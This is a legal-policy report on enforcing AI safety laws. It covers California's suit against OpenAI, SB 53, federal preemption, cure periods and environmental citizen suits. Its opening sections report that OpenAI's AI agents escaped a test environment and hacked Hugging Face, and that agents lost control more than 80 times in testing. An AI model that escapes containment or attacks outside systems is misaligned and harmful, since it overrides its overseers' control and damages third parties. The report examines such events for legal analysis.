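The attorney general's office was much more open about a larger case. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). Around the end of that month, it served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

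California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. He says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI, without proper oversight, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it omits or removes safeguards during such experiments. OpenAI allegedly missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and by its own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI was meanwhile assuring the public that it conducted such tests under strict control.

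Bonta relies on two laws that were not written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community. The attorney general can sue over a public nuisance on behalf of everyone, but a private person can sue only after suffering a special injury from it. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct, according to Lecher and to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

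The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, although two of the main allegations resemble violations of it. Bonta says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Under SB 53, he would have to show that the policies were part of the company's published framework, or that the statements concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The hack would not easily qualify as a critical safety incident either, since nobody has reported that it injured anyone. Only the fourth category of incident, deception by a model, might fit.

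The remedies probably matter more. SB 53 does not provide for the court order that Bonta wants. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication separately, so 400 of them would add up to $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, counted in this way, for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. A breach of SB 53 might also support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because that law covers "unlawful" practices.

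OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. The court has not assessed either side's account. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's response was not due before mid-December.

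Florida filed a ten-count suit over ChatGPT in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). By the time California sued, at least eight states had cases pending over the chatbot's alleged harms to children and adults.

### One enforcer or many

Scholars have long debated whether a legislature should rely on one public enforcer or also let private parties sue. In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975), William Landes and Richard Posner made an influential economic argument for public enforcement. They argued that because catching offenders is expensive, a government can deter an offense cheaply by catching a few and fining them heavily.

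Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping tests it promised in its safety framework, and the attorney general catches one such breach in ten. A fine above $20 million would make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. If private enforcers could keep that fine, they would spend heavily to catch more offenders. If they caught half, a breach would cost a developer more than $10 million on average, over five times the amount needed to deter it. Developers would then waste money avoiding anything that resembled a breach.

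This argument has little force against suits like the ones Oldham proposed, because his plaintiffs would not have kept any penalties. It raises a bigger problem for SB 53. If a court treated the skipped tests as one violation, a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million penalty would cost the developer $100,000 on average, a twentieth of what it saved. A state that relies on one enforcer needs either large penalties or a high chance of catching violations. California's penalties are low, and its chance of catching violations depends on how many people the attorney general can assign to the work.

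#### Staff and expertise

Little public information exists about the California attorney general's capacity to enforce SB 53. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Attorney General Bonta's office announced plans in late 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". SB 53 provides no money for enforcement. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, some of whom presumably have other cases. Eight lawyers are enough to bring one major suit, but the same office is supposed to check every large developer's reports and frameworks.

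Stephen Burbank, Sean Farhang and Herbert Kritzer, in *Private Enforcement* (2013), count extra resources among the main advantages of private suits. Private plaintiffs can also bring information that the government lacks. Both advantages would help enforce SB 53's publication duties, since checking whether a company has posted a report takes no special powers. The Midas Project did this checking without public money.

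An attorney general can investigate a company more easily than a private group can, because an attorney general can issue subpoenas before suing, while a private group must usually sue before it can demand documents. Bonta says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under a clause like Oldham's, a resident who gave notice on the day OpenAI announced the hack could have sued 30 days later, almost three months before Bonta did. But the resident would have had to plead an ongoing violation from little more than what OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to publish.

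Subpoenas have limits too. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the office is right, a company under formal state investigation withheld much of the information the state wanted, and an advocacy group could expect to get less.

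#### Discretion and consistency

Another argument for a public enforcer is that it can ignore violations that do not matter. Landes and Posner point out that statutes often prohibit more than legislators care about. SB 53, for instance, requires a developer to list the languages that a new model supports. An attorney general would be unlikely to sue over one missing language, but a private lawyer who could collect fees might. Florida law goes further by requiring its attorney general to determine that a suit serves the public interest. The Florida Attorney General's Office recites this finding in its complaint against OpenAI. A legislature could address the problem by limiting private suits to serious violations.

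Discretion is harder to defend when nobody can see how an office uses it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's allegation, so outsiders could not tell whether it had accepted OpenAI's reading of OpenAI's own framework, rejected it, or never considered the question. Other developers could learn nothing about how to interpret their own frameworks. A private suit would probably have produced a public ruling, although the Midas Project might have lost.

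Supporters of public enforcement also expect it to be more consistent, because one office can follow one policy while private plaintiffs bring different theories before different judges. That is true within a state, but exclusive enforcement in each state cannot give a company a single national standard. OpenAI, for example, faces attorneys general who rely on different laws and want different things. Florida's claims include negligence and strict liability, which makes a company responsible for harm even if it was careful, while California is asking for changes to how OpenAI tests models.

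#### Politics and capture

Having several public enforcers reduces the risk that a law will go unenforced because one of them fails to act. Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer describe private rights of action as a kind of insurance, because other people can still enforce a law if a future official loses interest in it or becomes too friendly with the industry (regulatory capture). Attorneys general in most states, including California, are elected, so their priorities can change with an election or the news.

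So far the record on AI does not show capture. Bonta, a Democrat, sued one of the most prominent companies in his state, five months after Florida's Republican attorney general sued the same company. After the Hugging Face hack, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. But these officials were responding to a famous hack and to reports of deaths, which any elected prosecutor would find hard to ignore. A private right of action would add most when a developer fails to follow an obscure part of its framework, because such failures attract far less attention.

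Industry influence has been easier to see in the legislature. California's legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it, so even a fully independent attorney general has a weaker law to enforce. In August 2026, a month after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the state should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Stronger safety duties would do little to help outsiders, who cannot enforce the existing ones.

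Matthew Stephenson's *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2005) proposes a compromise in which the agency that administers a law decides whether to allow private suits. It argues that such suits can make up for an agency's limited resources or lack of will, but can also lead to too much litigation and disrupt the agency's efforts to win cooperation, and that Congress often cannot predict which effect will dominate. Applied to SB 53, this approach might let residents sue over missing documents while the attorney general kept control of disputes about whether a company's tests were adequate. However, a captured agency could refuse to authorize any suits.

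### Congress and the state laws

Federal legislation could suspend much of this state system. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Section 121 would preempt (override) state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The draft would spare common-law remedies (claims that judges developed without a statute, such as negligence) and state laws that apply to businesses generally.

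In exchange, frontier developers would face federal duties similar to SB 53's, plus mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and possible civil penalties, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures anyone. If the agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on a model above the draft's computing threshold, the attack would probably have counted as such an incident.

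The draft drew criticism from both sides. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the lawmakers' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reported that a comprehensive AI bill was still before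 Congress in mid-November despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Section 121 of the June draft would probably suspend most of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, because they single out companies that train frontier models. States could try to keep some requirements in force by arguing that a report published at a model's release concerns its deployment, not its development. California's suit against OpenAI has a better chance of surviving, since both laws it cites apply to businesses of every kind. OpenAI could still object that a court order about how it tests unreleased models would, in effect, regulate development.

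The same distinction would affect anyone drafting a private right of action. If California added one to SB 53, Congress could suspend it along with the rest of the law, but a right to sue under a general consumer protection statute would probably remain.

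## Cure periods under attorney general enforcement: Colorado, Texas and state privacy laws

Colorado and Texas also leave enforcement of their main AI laws to the attorney general, who must usually warn a company and give it 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Colorado's law covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, and Texas's mostly bans AI built for harmful purposes. Neither is aimed at frontier models, but they are examples of two ways to write a cure clause, and older state privacy laws offer some evidence of how companies respond to one.

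### Colorado's rewrite

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, which required companies to take reasonable care to keep high-risk AI systems from discriminating. Legislators postponed it after businesses complained. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the U.S. Justice Department moved to join the case, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The legislature then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on May 14. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027.

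They apply when an automated system materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The company using the system must tell people about it beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. It must also let that person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

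Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, as Holland & Knight (2026) noted. A person who suffers discrimination can still sue under Colorado's existing antidiscrimination law, where the new cure period does not apply. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the version that sponsors introduced, lets the attorney general sue without offering a cure period in three situations:

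- The attorney general considers a cure impossible.
- The company broke the law knowingly.
- The company broke the law repeatedly.

The signed law keeps the exceptions for knowing and repeated violations, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Companies will probably argue about what "repeatedly" means. If a landlord's software rejects 500 applicants and the landlord explains none of the decisions, that could be one violation or 500. If it counts as 500, almost any company with a faulty process would lose its right to cure.

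### The dispute over the expiry date

The right to cure ends on January 1, 2030. According to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, said the bill was "98%" the proposal of a working group that the governor had appointed. The only change he requested was the expiry date, because he thought the right should not last indefinitely.

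Adam Burrows, of the venture capital firm Range Ventures, told the newspaper that he was comfortable with everything except the cure language. He argued that a start-up founded two years from now may not know which disclosures apply to it and should have the same chance to correct mistakes as companies do today. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments but thought the bill struck a reasonable balance. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, speaking for a coalition of labor and civic groups, was "cautiously optimistic" about the working group's draft. His published comments were about disclosures to workers, patients and consumers, and he took no position on the expiry date.

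Burrows is right that new companies will keep making beginners' mistakes after 2030. But by then the attorney general's rules should have been in place for about three years, so the law should be easier to understand. Letting each company cure only its first violation would answer his objection without protecting established companies forever.

Starting in 2030, the attorney general can still send a warning letter, but companies will no longer be entitled to one. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the signed law, the attorney general must give notice for any suit filed before January 1, 2030. Under that wording, companies may lose the protection slightly earlier, because the attorney general could discover a violation in December 2029, wait until January, and sue without notice.

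### Texas's cure clause

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in effect since January 2026, prohibits several kinds of AI systems, including those that intentionally encourage suicide, violence or crime and those intended to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general must notify a company in writing of the specific provisions it has allegedly broken. The notice need not describe the evidence or explain what would count as a cure. A chatbot company accused of encouraging self-harm might have to ask which conversations led to the accusation.

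To prevent a suit, the company must cure the violation within the 60 days and send the attorney general a written statement that it has:

1. cured the alleged violation
2. provided documents showing how it did so
3. made any changes to its internal policies needed to reasonably prevent further violations

These requirements make it harder for a company to correct one violation and continue the same practice. They also give the attorney general a record to compare with the company's later conduct. SB 26-189, as introduced, did not require a company to send the attorney general any response.

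| | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cure | 60 days | 60 days |
| Who decides whether a cure is possible | Attorney general, before suing | Court, when setting the penalty |
| Right to cure a knowing violation | No | Yes |
| Right to cure a repeated violation | No | Yes |
| Proof of cure | Not specified | Written statement and documents |
| Expiry | January 1, 2030 | None |

Texas's cure period has no exception for knowing violations, which is odd because most of the law's prohibitions on private companies apply only to intentional conduct. A company that deliberately built a system to discriminate could still avoid a penalty by stopping within 60 days.

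Texas also makes no exception for violations that cannot be cured. They carry a higher penalty, $80,000 to $200,000 instead of $10,000 to $12,000, but the attorney general must still wait 60 days to sue. The wait also applies to requests for injunctions, so if a chatbot were encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, the office would have to sue under another law to get a faster court order.

A company that falsely reported a cure would face a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for breaching its statement. It would risk more from the penalty for continued violations, which is $2,000 to $40,000 per day. Another 90 days of violation would bring penalties of $180,000 to $3.6 million.

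Members of the public can complain through a form on the attorney general's website, and the office can then demand information from the company. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that it is unclear whether the office can make such demands without a complaint. Complaints may therefore matter a good deal in Texas, even though the public cannot sue.

### Which violations a company can cure

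A company can easily cure a missing notice or an unpublished policy by publishing it. Earlier visitors to its website lacked information they should have had, but the harm to each of them is usually small. A company cannot fully cure a data leak, because it can improve its security but cannot retrieve what thieves have copied. Releasing an AI model without required safety tests is also hard to cure. Later tests would show whether the model was dangerous, but people would already have used it, and if the developer had published the model's weights, it could not recall the copies.

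Some violations can be only partly corrected. If a Colorado landlord's software rejects an applicant and the landlord doesn't explain why, the landlord can still send the explanation late and have a person review the decision, but by then someone else may be living in the apartment. Whether the landlord has cured the violation depends on whether "cure" means only complying from then on or also repairing the harm. SB 26-189, as introduced, did not define the term.

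Late reports can also be impossible to cure if people needed the information promptly. Omni Healthcare took more than 14 months to tell Connecticut about a ransomware attack in which criminals stole the data of 330 residents. It paid the state $105,000, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). Reporting a serious AI incident a year late would be just as hard to put right, although the developer could say it had now filed the required report.

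A legislature can reduce these disputes by listing the violations that qualify for a cure. California's Proposition 65, a law on toxic chemicals, does this with a 14-day cure for certain missing warning signs. The 30-day cure in Oldham's initiative covered every violation that a private plaintiff could sue over.

### Cure notices in practice

California began enforcing its Consumer Privacy Act in July 2020 by sending notices that gave businesses 30 days to comply. A year later, Attorney General Bonta announced that 75 percent of the notified businesses had complied in time. The rest were within their 30 days or under investigation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Attorney General Sees Great Progress with CCPA Enforcement* (2021). The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of notices, which the law firms' accounts of the announcement do not give.

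ZwillGen's *First Year of CCPA Enforcement is Dominated by the "Cure" Period* (2021) reported that California announced no fines that year. Bonta's office published about 30 examples, many of them about inadequate privacy notices or requests not to sell personal data. JD Supra noted that in every example the company cured the violation and paid no penalty. From 2023, California let the attorney general decide whether to offer a cure period, according to Dechert's *It's a Wrap*.

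Connecticut has published more detail. Its Data Privacy Act took effect in July 2023 with a 60-day cure provision that expired at the end of 2024. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024) counted more than a dozen cure notices in the first six months. Ten were about privacy policies, some of which omitted consumers' rights entirely or had opt-out links that did not work. Others went to a grocery store that used biometric software against shoplifters, a car brand, and a messaging app for teenagers.

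Connecticut's legislature had asked how many violations companies had cured, but the attorney general's office said it was too early to be certain. Several companies had updated their policies quickly, but others had made only partial repairs, and every case had needed further follow-up. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the office had sent over two dozen cure notices about privacy policies and that nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply, which does not establish that they had fully cured the violations.

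The exception was TicketNetwork, an online ticket seller. On November 9, 2023, the office notified the company that its privacy notice was largely unreadable and that some of the tools for exercising privacy rights did not work. TicketNetwork had until January 8, 2024 to fix these problems but took until December, while repeatedly telling the office that it had already fixed them, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025). The settlement came 20 months after the notice. If Connecticut had required companies to document their cures, as Texas does, the false assurances might have been exposed sooner.

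Oregon had a 30-day cure period from July 2024 until the end of 2025. In the first six months, its privacy unit, then two lawyers and two analysts, opened and closed 21 cure matters, and most companies made changes quickly, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025). A second *Enforcement Report* (2025), on the full first year, put the total at 38. Of the 214 complaints the unit had received, 91 concerned the privacy law and companies or data that it covered. Some of those were duplicates, and in other cases the company was already complying.

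All three states were mainly correcting defects that anyone could see on a website. But when Connecticut began to enforce new protections for minors, it issued only two violation notices in the first year and relied more on requests for information, because many of the problems were complex and "not easily 'fixed'". An AI law that requires companies to publish documents would produce many cases about visible defects. Disputes over whether a developer tested its model adequately would be more like Connecticut's investigations into children's apps.

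### Does a guaranteed cure remove the reason to comply?

The main argument against a guaranteed cure is that a company loses nothing by waiting for a notice. Suppose complying costs $50,000 a year, and the attorney general catches one violator in ten each year. Without a cure period, a penalty above $500,000 would make it unprofitable to ignore the law. A heavier fine can normally make up for a low chance of detection, but with a guaranteed cure no fine would be high enough, because the company could always avoid it by complying after the notice arrived. On average, it would wait ten years for a notice and save about $500,000.

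Colorado's exception for knowing violations is meant for companies that read the law and decide not to comply until the attorney general sends a letter. But the attorney general would have to prove that the violation was knowing, which would be hard because careful executives would not put such a plan in writing.

Supporters of cure periods reply that many violators have misunderstood the law or never heard of it, and that a letter corrects them faster and more cheaply than a lawsuit. If an office had 2,000 lawyer-hours a year and spent 20 on each notice and 1,000 on each suit, it could send 100 notices or file two suits. At California's rate, the notices would bring 75 companies into compliance. The suits would achieve more only if each one led at least 37 other companies to comply. Well-publicized suits might do that, but an office can't count on it.

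This saving is much greater for a public office than for an advocacy group, which must usually pay for an investigation itself if it ends in a cure.

The record supports the supporters' claim about companies that receive notices. Most responded, some within weeks, and small teams handled dozens of cases. Connecticut's experience with partial repairs and constant follow-up suggests that the process takes more work than sending a letter, but less than suing every company.

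The argument about incentives depends on companies that have not received a notice, and there is much less evidence about them. In April 2025, 21 months after its law took effect, Connecticut was still finding privacy notices with "glaring facial deficiencies", including some that companies had not updated for years. Oregon reported that many of the companies that drew complaints were failing to give consumers a proper list of the third parties that had received their data, more than a year after that duty began. These failures are consistent with companies waiting for letters, but also with companies being unaware of the law. Connecticut issued another round of notices after its cure period expired, so ending the guaranteed chance to cure did not quickly solve the problem.

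A better test would be to check a random sample of companies before and after a state's cure period ends, and compare them with companies in a state that kept its cure period. The three states published counts of notices and complaints, which cannot show how many companies were breaking the law unnoticed.

Until someone does that study, the case for a cure period depends heavily on whom a law covers. Colorado's law applies to employers and landlords of every size, and many will make honest mistakes. Frontier developers are few and can afford specialist lawyers, and some lobbied over the laws they must now follow. They have little need for a warning that they must publish a safety report, although they might reasonably want one where a new rule is ambiguous.

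Colorado should eventually supply better figures, because from January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered, how many companies missed them, and how many violations it considered impossible to cure. But the bill as introduced put this duty in the same subsection as the right to cure, and both expired together. The legislature would then receive reports in 2028 and 2029 but none covering the years after the right to cure ends, when a comparison would be most useful.

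## Citizen suits under US environmental law

Oldham's private enforcement clause resembles one that Congress first wrote into the Clean Air Act of 1970, which let private citizens sue polluters in federal court after giving notice. Congress put similar clauses into nearly every major environmental law that followed, and lawyers call the resulting cases citizen suits. These suits have a much longer record than any AI law, and federal judges have spent decades deciding their limits.

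Congress wanted citizens to act when regulators would not. *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025) quotes Senator Philip Hart, who complained during hearings on the Clean Water Act that federal officials could have gone to court over pollution in Lake Superior but had let it continue. Opponents of citizen suits replied that courts lacked the scientific expertise of agencies. Some supporters wanted citizens to receive a share of any fine as payment for finding violations, but Congress left this out of the 1972 act.

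### Section 505 of the Clean Water Act

Citizens sue polluters under the Clean Water Act more than under any other statute. A factory or sewage plant that discharges into a river needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant it may release. The permit holder must measure its own discharges and report the results, and anyone can compare the reports with the permit.

Section 505 of the act, *Citizen suits* in the U.S. Code, lets "any citizen" sue a polluter that exceeds its limits. It defines a citizen as a person with "an interest which is or may be adversely affected", so a plaintiff needs some connection to the pollution. A case goes through these steps:

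1. The citizen notifies the polluter, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then waits 60 days. There is no wait for violations of the standards for toxic pollutants or new plants.
2. If EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" a court case to require compliance, the citizen cannot file a separate suit but can join a federal one. This is the diligent-prosecution bar.
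3. Otherwise the citizen sues in the federal district where the pollution source is, and sends a copy of the complaint to EPA and the US attorney general.
4. The judge can order the polluter to comply and impose civil penalties, now more than $68,000 per day for each violation. The money goes to the US Treasury.
5. If the two sides settle, the federal government has 45 days to review the proposed judgment before the court can enter it.
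6. The judge may award legal fees to a "prevailing or substantially prevailing party".

The statutes allow either side to recover attorney's fees, but courts generally make a losing citizen plaintiff pay the defendant's fees only if the suit was frivolous. In practice, this is close to one-way fee-shifting in plaintiffs' favor.

Section 505 answers several questions that Oldham left open:

| | Section 505 | Oldham's section 7(d) |
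|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice | Polluter, EPA and the state | Not specified |
| Wait before suing | 60 days, with exceptions | 30 days, no exceptions |
| Effect of a government suit | Blocks a private one | Not specified |
| Penalties in private suits | Yes, paid to the Treasury | No |
| Government review of settlements | 45 days | None |

EPA's regulations also specify what a notice must contain, including the standard violated, the place and the dates. In February 2026 the agency proposed requiring citizens to send notices under seven environmental laws electronically, through one central office, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes “Prior Notice” Rule to Require Electronic Submission* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the change to help EPA deal with alleged violations before anyone sues (*EPA Proposes New Citizen Suit Notice Requirements*, 2026).

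### Defective notices and past violations

Courts enforce the notice rule strictly. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), Oregon dairy farmers had sued over pollution from a neighboring county landfill, under a waste law with a nearly identical notice clause. They had warned the county a year before suing but had not told EPA or the state. They notified both agencies the day after the county raised the omission, eleven months into the case. The trial judge let the case continue and ordered the county to fix the problem. The Supreme Court held, 7–2, that the judge should have dismissed the suit because giving notice after filing could not cure the defect. The farmers could still give proper notice and sue again, but more than seven years had passed since they first filed.

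*Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) concerned violations that had already stopped. A Virginia meatpacker had repeatedly broken its discharge permit, most recently a few weeks before two environmental groups sued, and the trial judge imposed a penalty of $1,285,322. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside. Section 505 allows suits against a polluter alleged "to be in violation", and the Court read this phrase to require a violation that is continuous, or intermittent and likely to recur. On remand, the lower courts found that some of the violations met this test and upheld part of the penalty.

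The justices reasoned that notice gives a polluter the chance to comply and make a suit unnecessary, so notice would be pointless if citizens could sue even after the polluter complied. They also wanted to protect bargains between regulators and companies. EPA might agree not to seek penalties if a company installed expensive equipment that the law did not require. A citizen who sued for the same penalties months later would undermine that deal. This would change the role of citizens from "interstitial to potentially intrusive", a phrase Justice Stevens later quoted.

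The 60-day notice period works much like a cure period, although Congress did not write one. A polluter that permanently fixes the problem within 60 days avoids a citizen suit, but the government can still seek penalties for the past violations. In 1990 Congress changed the rule for the Clean Air Act alone, allowing citizens to sue over past violations if there is evidence that the polluter repeated them. Similar wording in an AI law would allow suits against a developer that published its safety report late every year, just after receiving a notice.

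### When a government case blocks a private one

The bar in section 505 applies only once the government has gone to court; a warning letter or an investigation does not trigger it. A separate clause blocks citizens from seeking penalties while an agency is pursuing its own through administrative proceedings. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Boston held that this clause does not stop citizens from asking for an injunction, abandoning its 1991 ruling. Rosser and Perkins (2022), writing from the defense side in *Supplement or Supplant?*, argue that recent decisions have given citizen suits a larger role than Congress intended.

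A company facing a citizen suit may prefer to be sued by a friendly agency. When Friends of the Earth gave notice in 1992 that it would sue Laidlaw, the operator of a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina, Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue first. Laidlaw drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. On the last day of the notice period, the state settled for $100,000 and a promise that Laidlaw would make "every effort" to comply. The trial judge held that the state had not diligently prosecuted the case, so the citizen suit could proceed.

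If California had a bar like section 505's for AI, Attorney General Bonta's investigation of OpenAI would not have blocked a private suit. His November lawsuit might not have either. It relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, so a group suing over a breach of SB 53 could argue that the state was not enforcing the same requirement. Preventing two cases about the same events would require broader wording.

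### Standing: *Lujan*, *Steel Co.* and *Laidlaw*

Even a citizen who satisfies section 505 needs standing under Article III. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) set out the modern test of injury, cause and remedy, and required the injury to be actual or imminent. Defenders of Wildlife wanted federal agencies to consider endangered species when funding projects abroad. Two of its members had visited affected habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return. The Court held that these "some day" intentions were not enough, though Justice Kennedy suggested that plane tickets might have been. The Court also held that Congress could not give everyone standing simply by letting anyone sue.

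*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) is the closest precedent for a suit over a missing AI safety report, because it also concerned unfiled reports. A 1986 law on emergency planning requires companies to file yearly forms about the hazardous chemicals they keep and release. A small manufacturer in Chicago had filed none since the first deadlines in 1988. In 1995 an environmental group sent the required notices, and the company then filed all its overdue forms. EPA decided not to act, and the group sued when the 60-day notice period ended.

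The Steel Company's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the company had complied "within the cure period", although the statute provided only for notice. The business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation supported the company in *The Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1997), objecting that activists could collect windfall fees just by showing that a report was late. The Department of Justice took the other side, arguing in a brief that citizens could sue companies that filed their reports only after receiving a notice.

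The group said that it used the forms to inform the public, and that members who lived near the plant used them to prepare for accidents. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether going without this information was an injury. It held that even if it was, nothing the group had asked for would repair it:

| Request | Why it did not give the group standing |
|---|---|
| A declaration that the company broke the law | Nobody disputed that it had |
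| The right to inspect the plant and its records | This could only prevent future violations, and the group alleged none |
| Copies of the company's future reports to EPA | Same reason |
| Penalties of $25,000 per day for each violation | The money would go to the Treasury |
| The costs of investigating and suing | Nobody can get standing by suing for the cost of suing |

Six justices took this view. The other three agreed that the case should end, but only because they read the statute as excluding wholly past violations, as section 505 does.

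Justice Stevens, who wrote for those three, argued that punishing a wrongdoer repairs an injury because it makes a repetition less likely. He pointed out that private people in England and early America regularly prosecuted crimes and gained nothing but a conviction. He also found it odd that paying the group even a peppercorn would apparently have changed the result. The majority had said that penalties might count as compensation if the plaintiff received them, which suggests that legislators could solve the problem by giving plaintiffs a share of the penalty. Congress rejected that idea in 1972. Hecker's *EPCRA Citizen Suits After Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* examined how Congress could restore suits over past reporting violations.

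*Steel Co.* gives companies the same incentive as a guaranteed cure period, which is to delay compliance until they receive notice. The manufacturer ignored its filing deadlines for seven years, then defeated the citizen suit by filing the forms after it received notice. Only the government could still punish it, and EPA had chosen not to.

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) limited the damage that earlier standing rulings had done to citizen suits. Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995, and local people testified that they had stopped fishing and swimming in the river because they feared the pollution. The trial judge found no proof of harm to the environment but imposed a penalty of $405,800. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that reasonable fear that kept people away from the river was an injury. It also held that a penalty paid to the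 Treasury could redress that injury by deterring further violations, since Laidlaw was still breaking its permit when the citizens sued. Laidlaw's later compliance did not automatically end the case. Justice Scalia complained in dissent that the ruling turned a plaintiff into "a self-appointed mini-EPA" (quoted in Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021, *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*).

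Under the two cases, a company will probably escape penalties if it complies before a citizen sues, but may have to pay if it complies afterward.

### Missing information as an injury

In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), decided three months after *Steel Co.*, the Court took up the question it had left open. Voters wanted a lobbying group to disclose its donors and spending, which they believed election law required. The Court held that the voters were injured because they lacked information that would help them judge candidates, even though many other people lacked it too.

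*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made such claims harder. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly labeled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Court held, 5–4, that the other 6,332 could not sue over the false label because nobody outside the company had seen it. All 8,185 also complained that TransUnion had sent them required information in the wrong format. The Court held that only Ramirez had standing to bring that claim, because nobody else had shown that the format made any difference to them. It added that people who never receive required information must show some harmful consequence.

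In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge by anti-abortion doctors and medical associations to federal rules on the drug mifepristone. The associations said they had spent money studying the drug's risks and informing the public. The Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a policy.

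### A federal suit over an unpublished AI safety report

Suppose Congress copied section 505 into a law on frontier AI, and a developer released a model without the required safety report. No court has considered such a case, so the following is an inference from the decisions above. Much would depend on when the developer published:

| When the developer publishes | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Within 60 days of the notice | No suit, unless the violation is likely to recur |
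| After the suit begins | A plaintiff who had standing at the start can still seek penalties |
| Never | The court can order publication if the plaintiff shows an injury |

A judgment for penalties in the second situation would also avoid the problem with fees that *Buckhannon* created for plaintiffs whose opponents give in.

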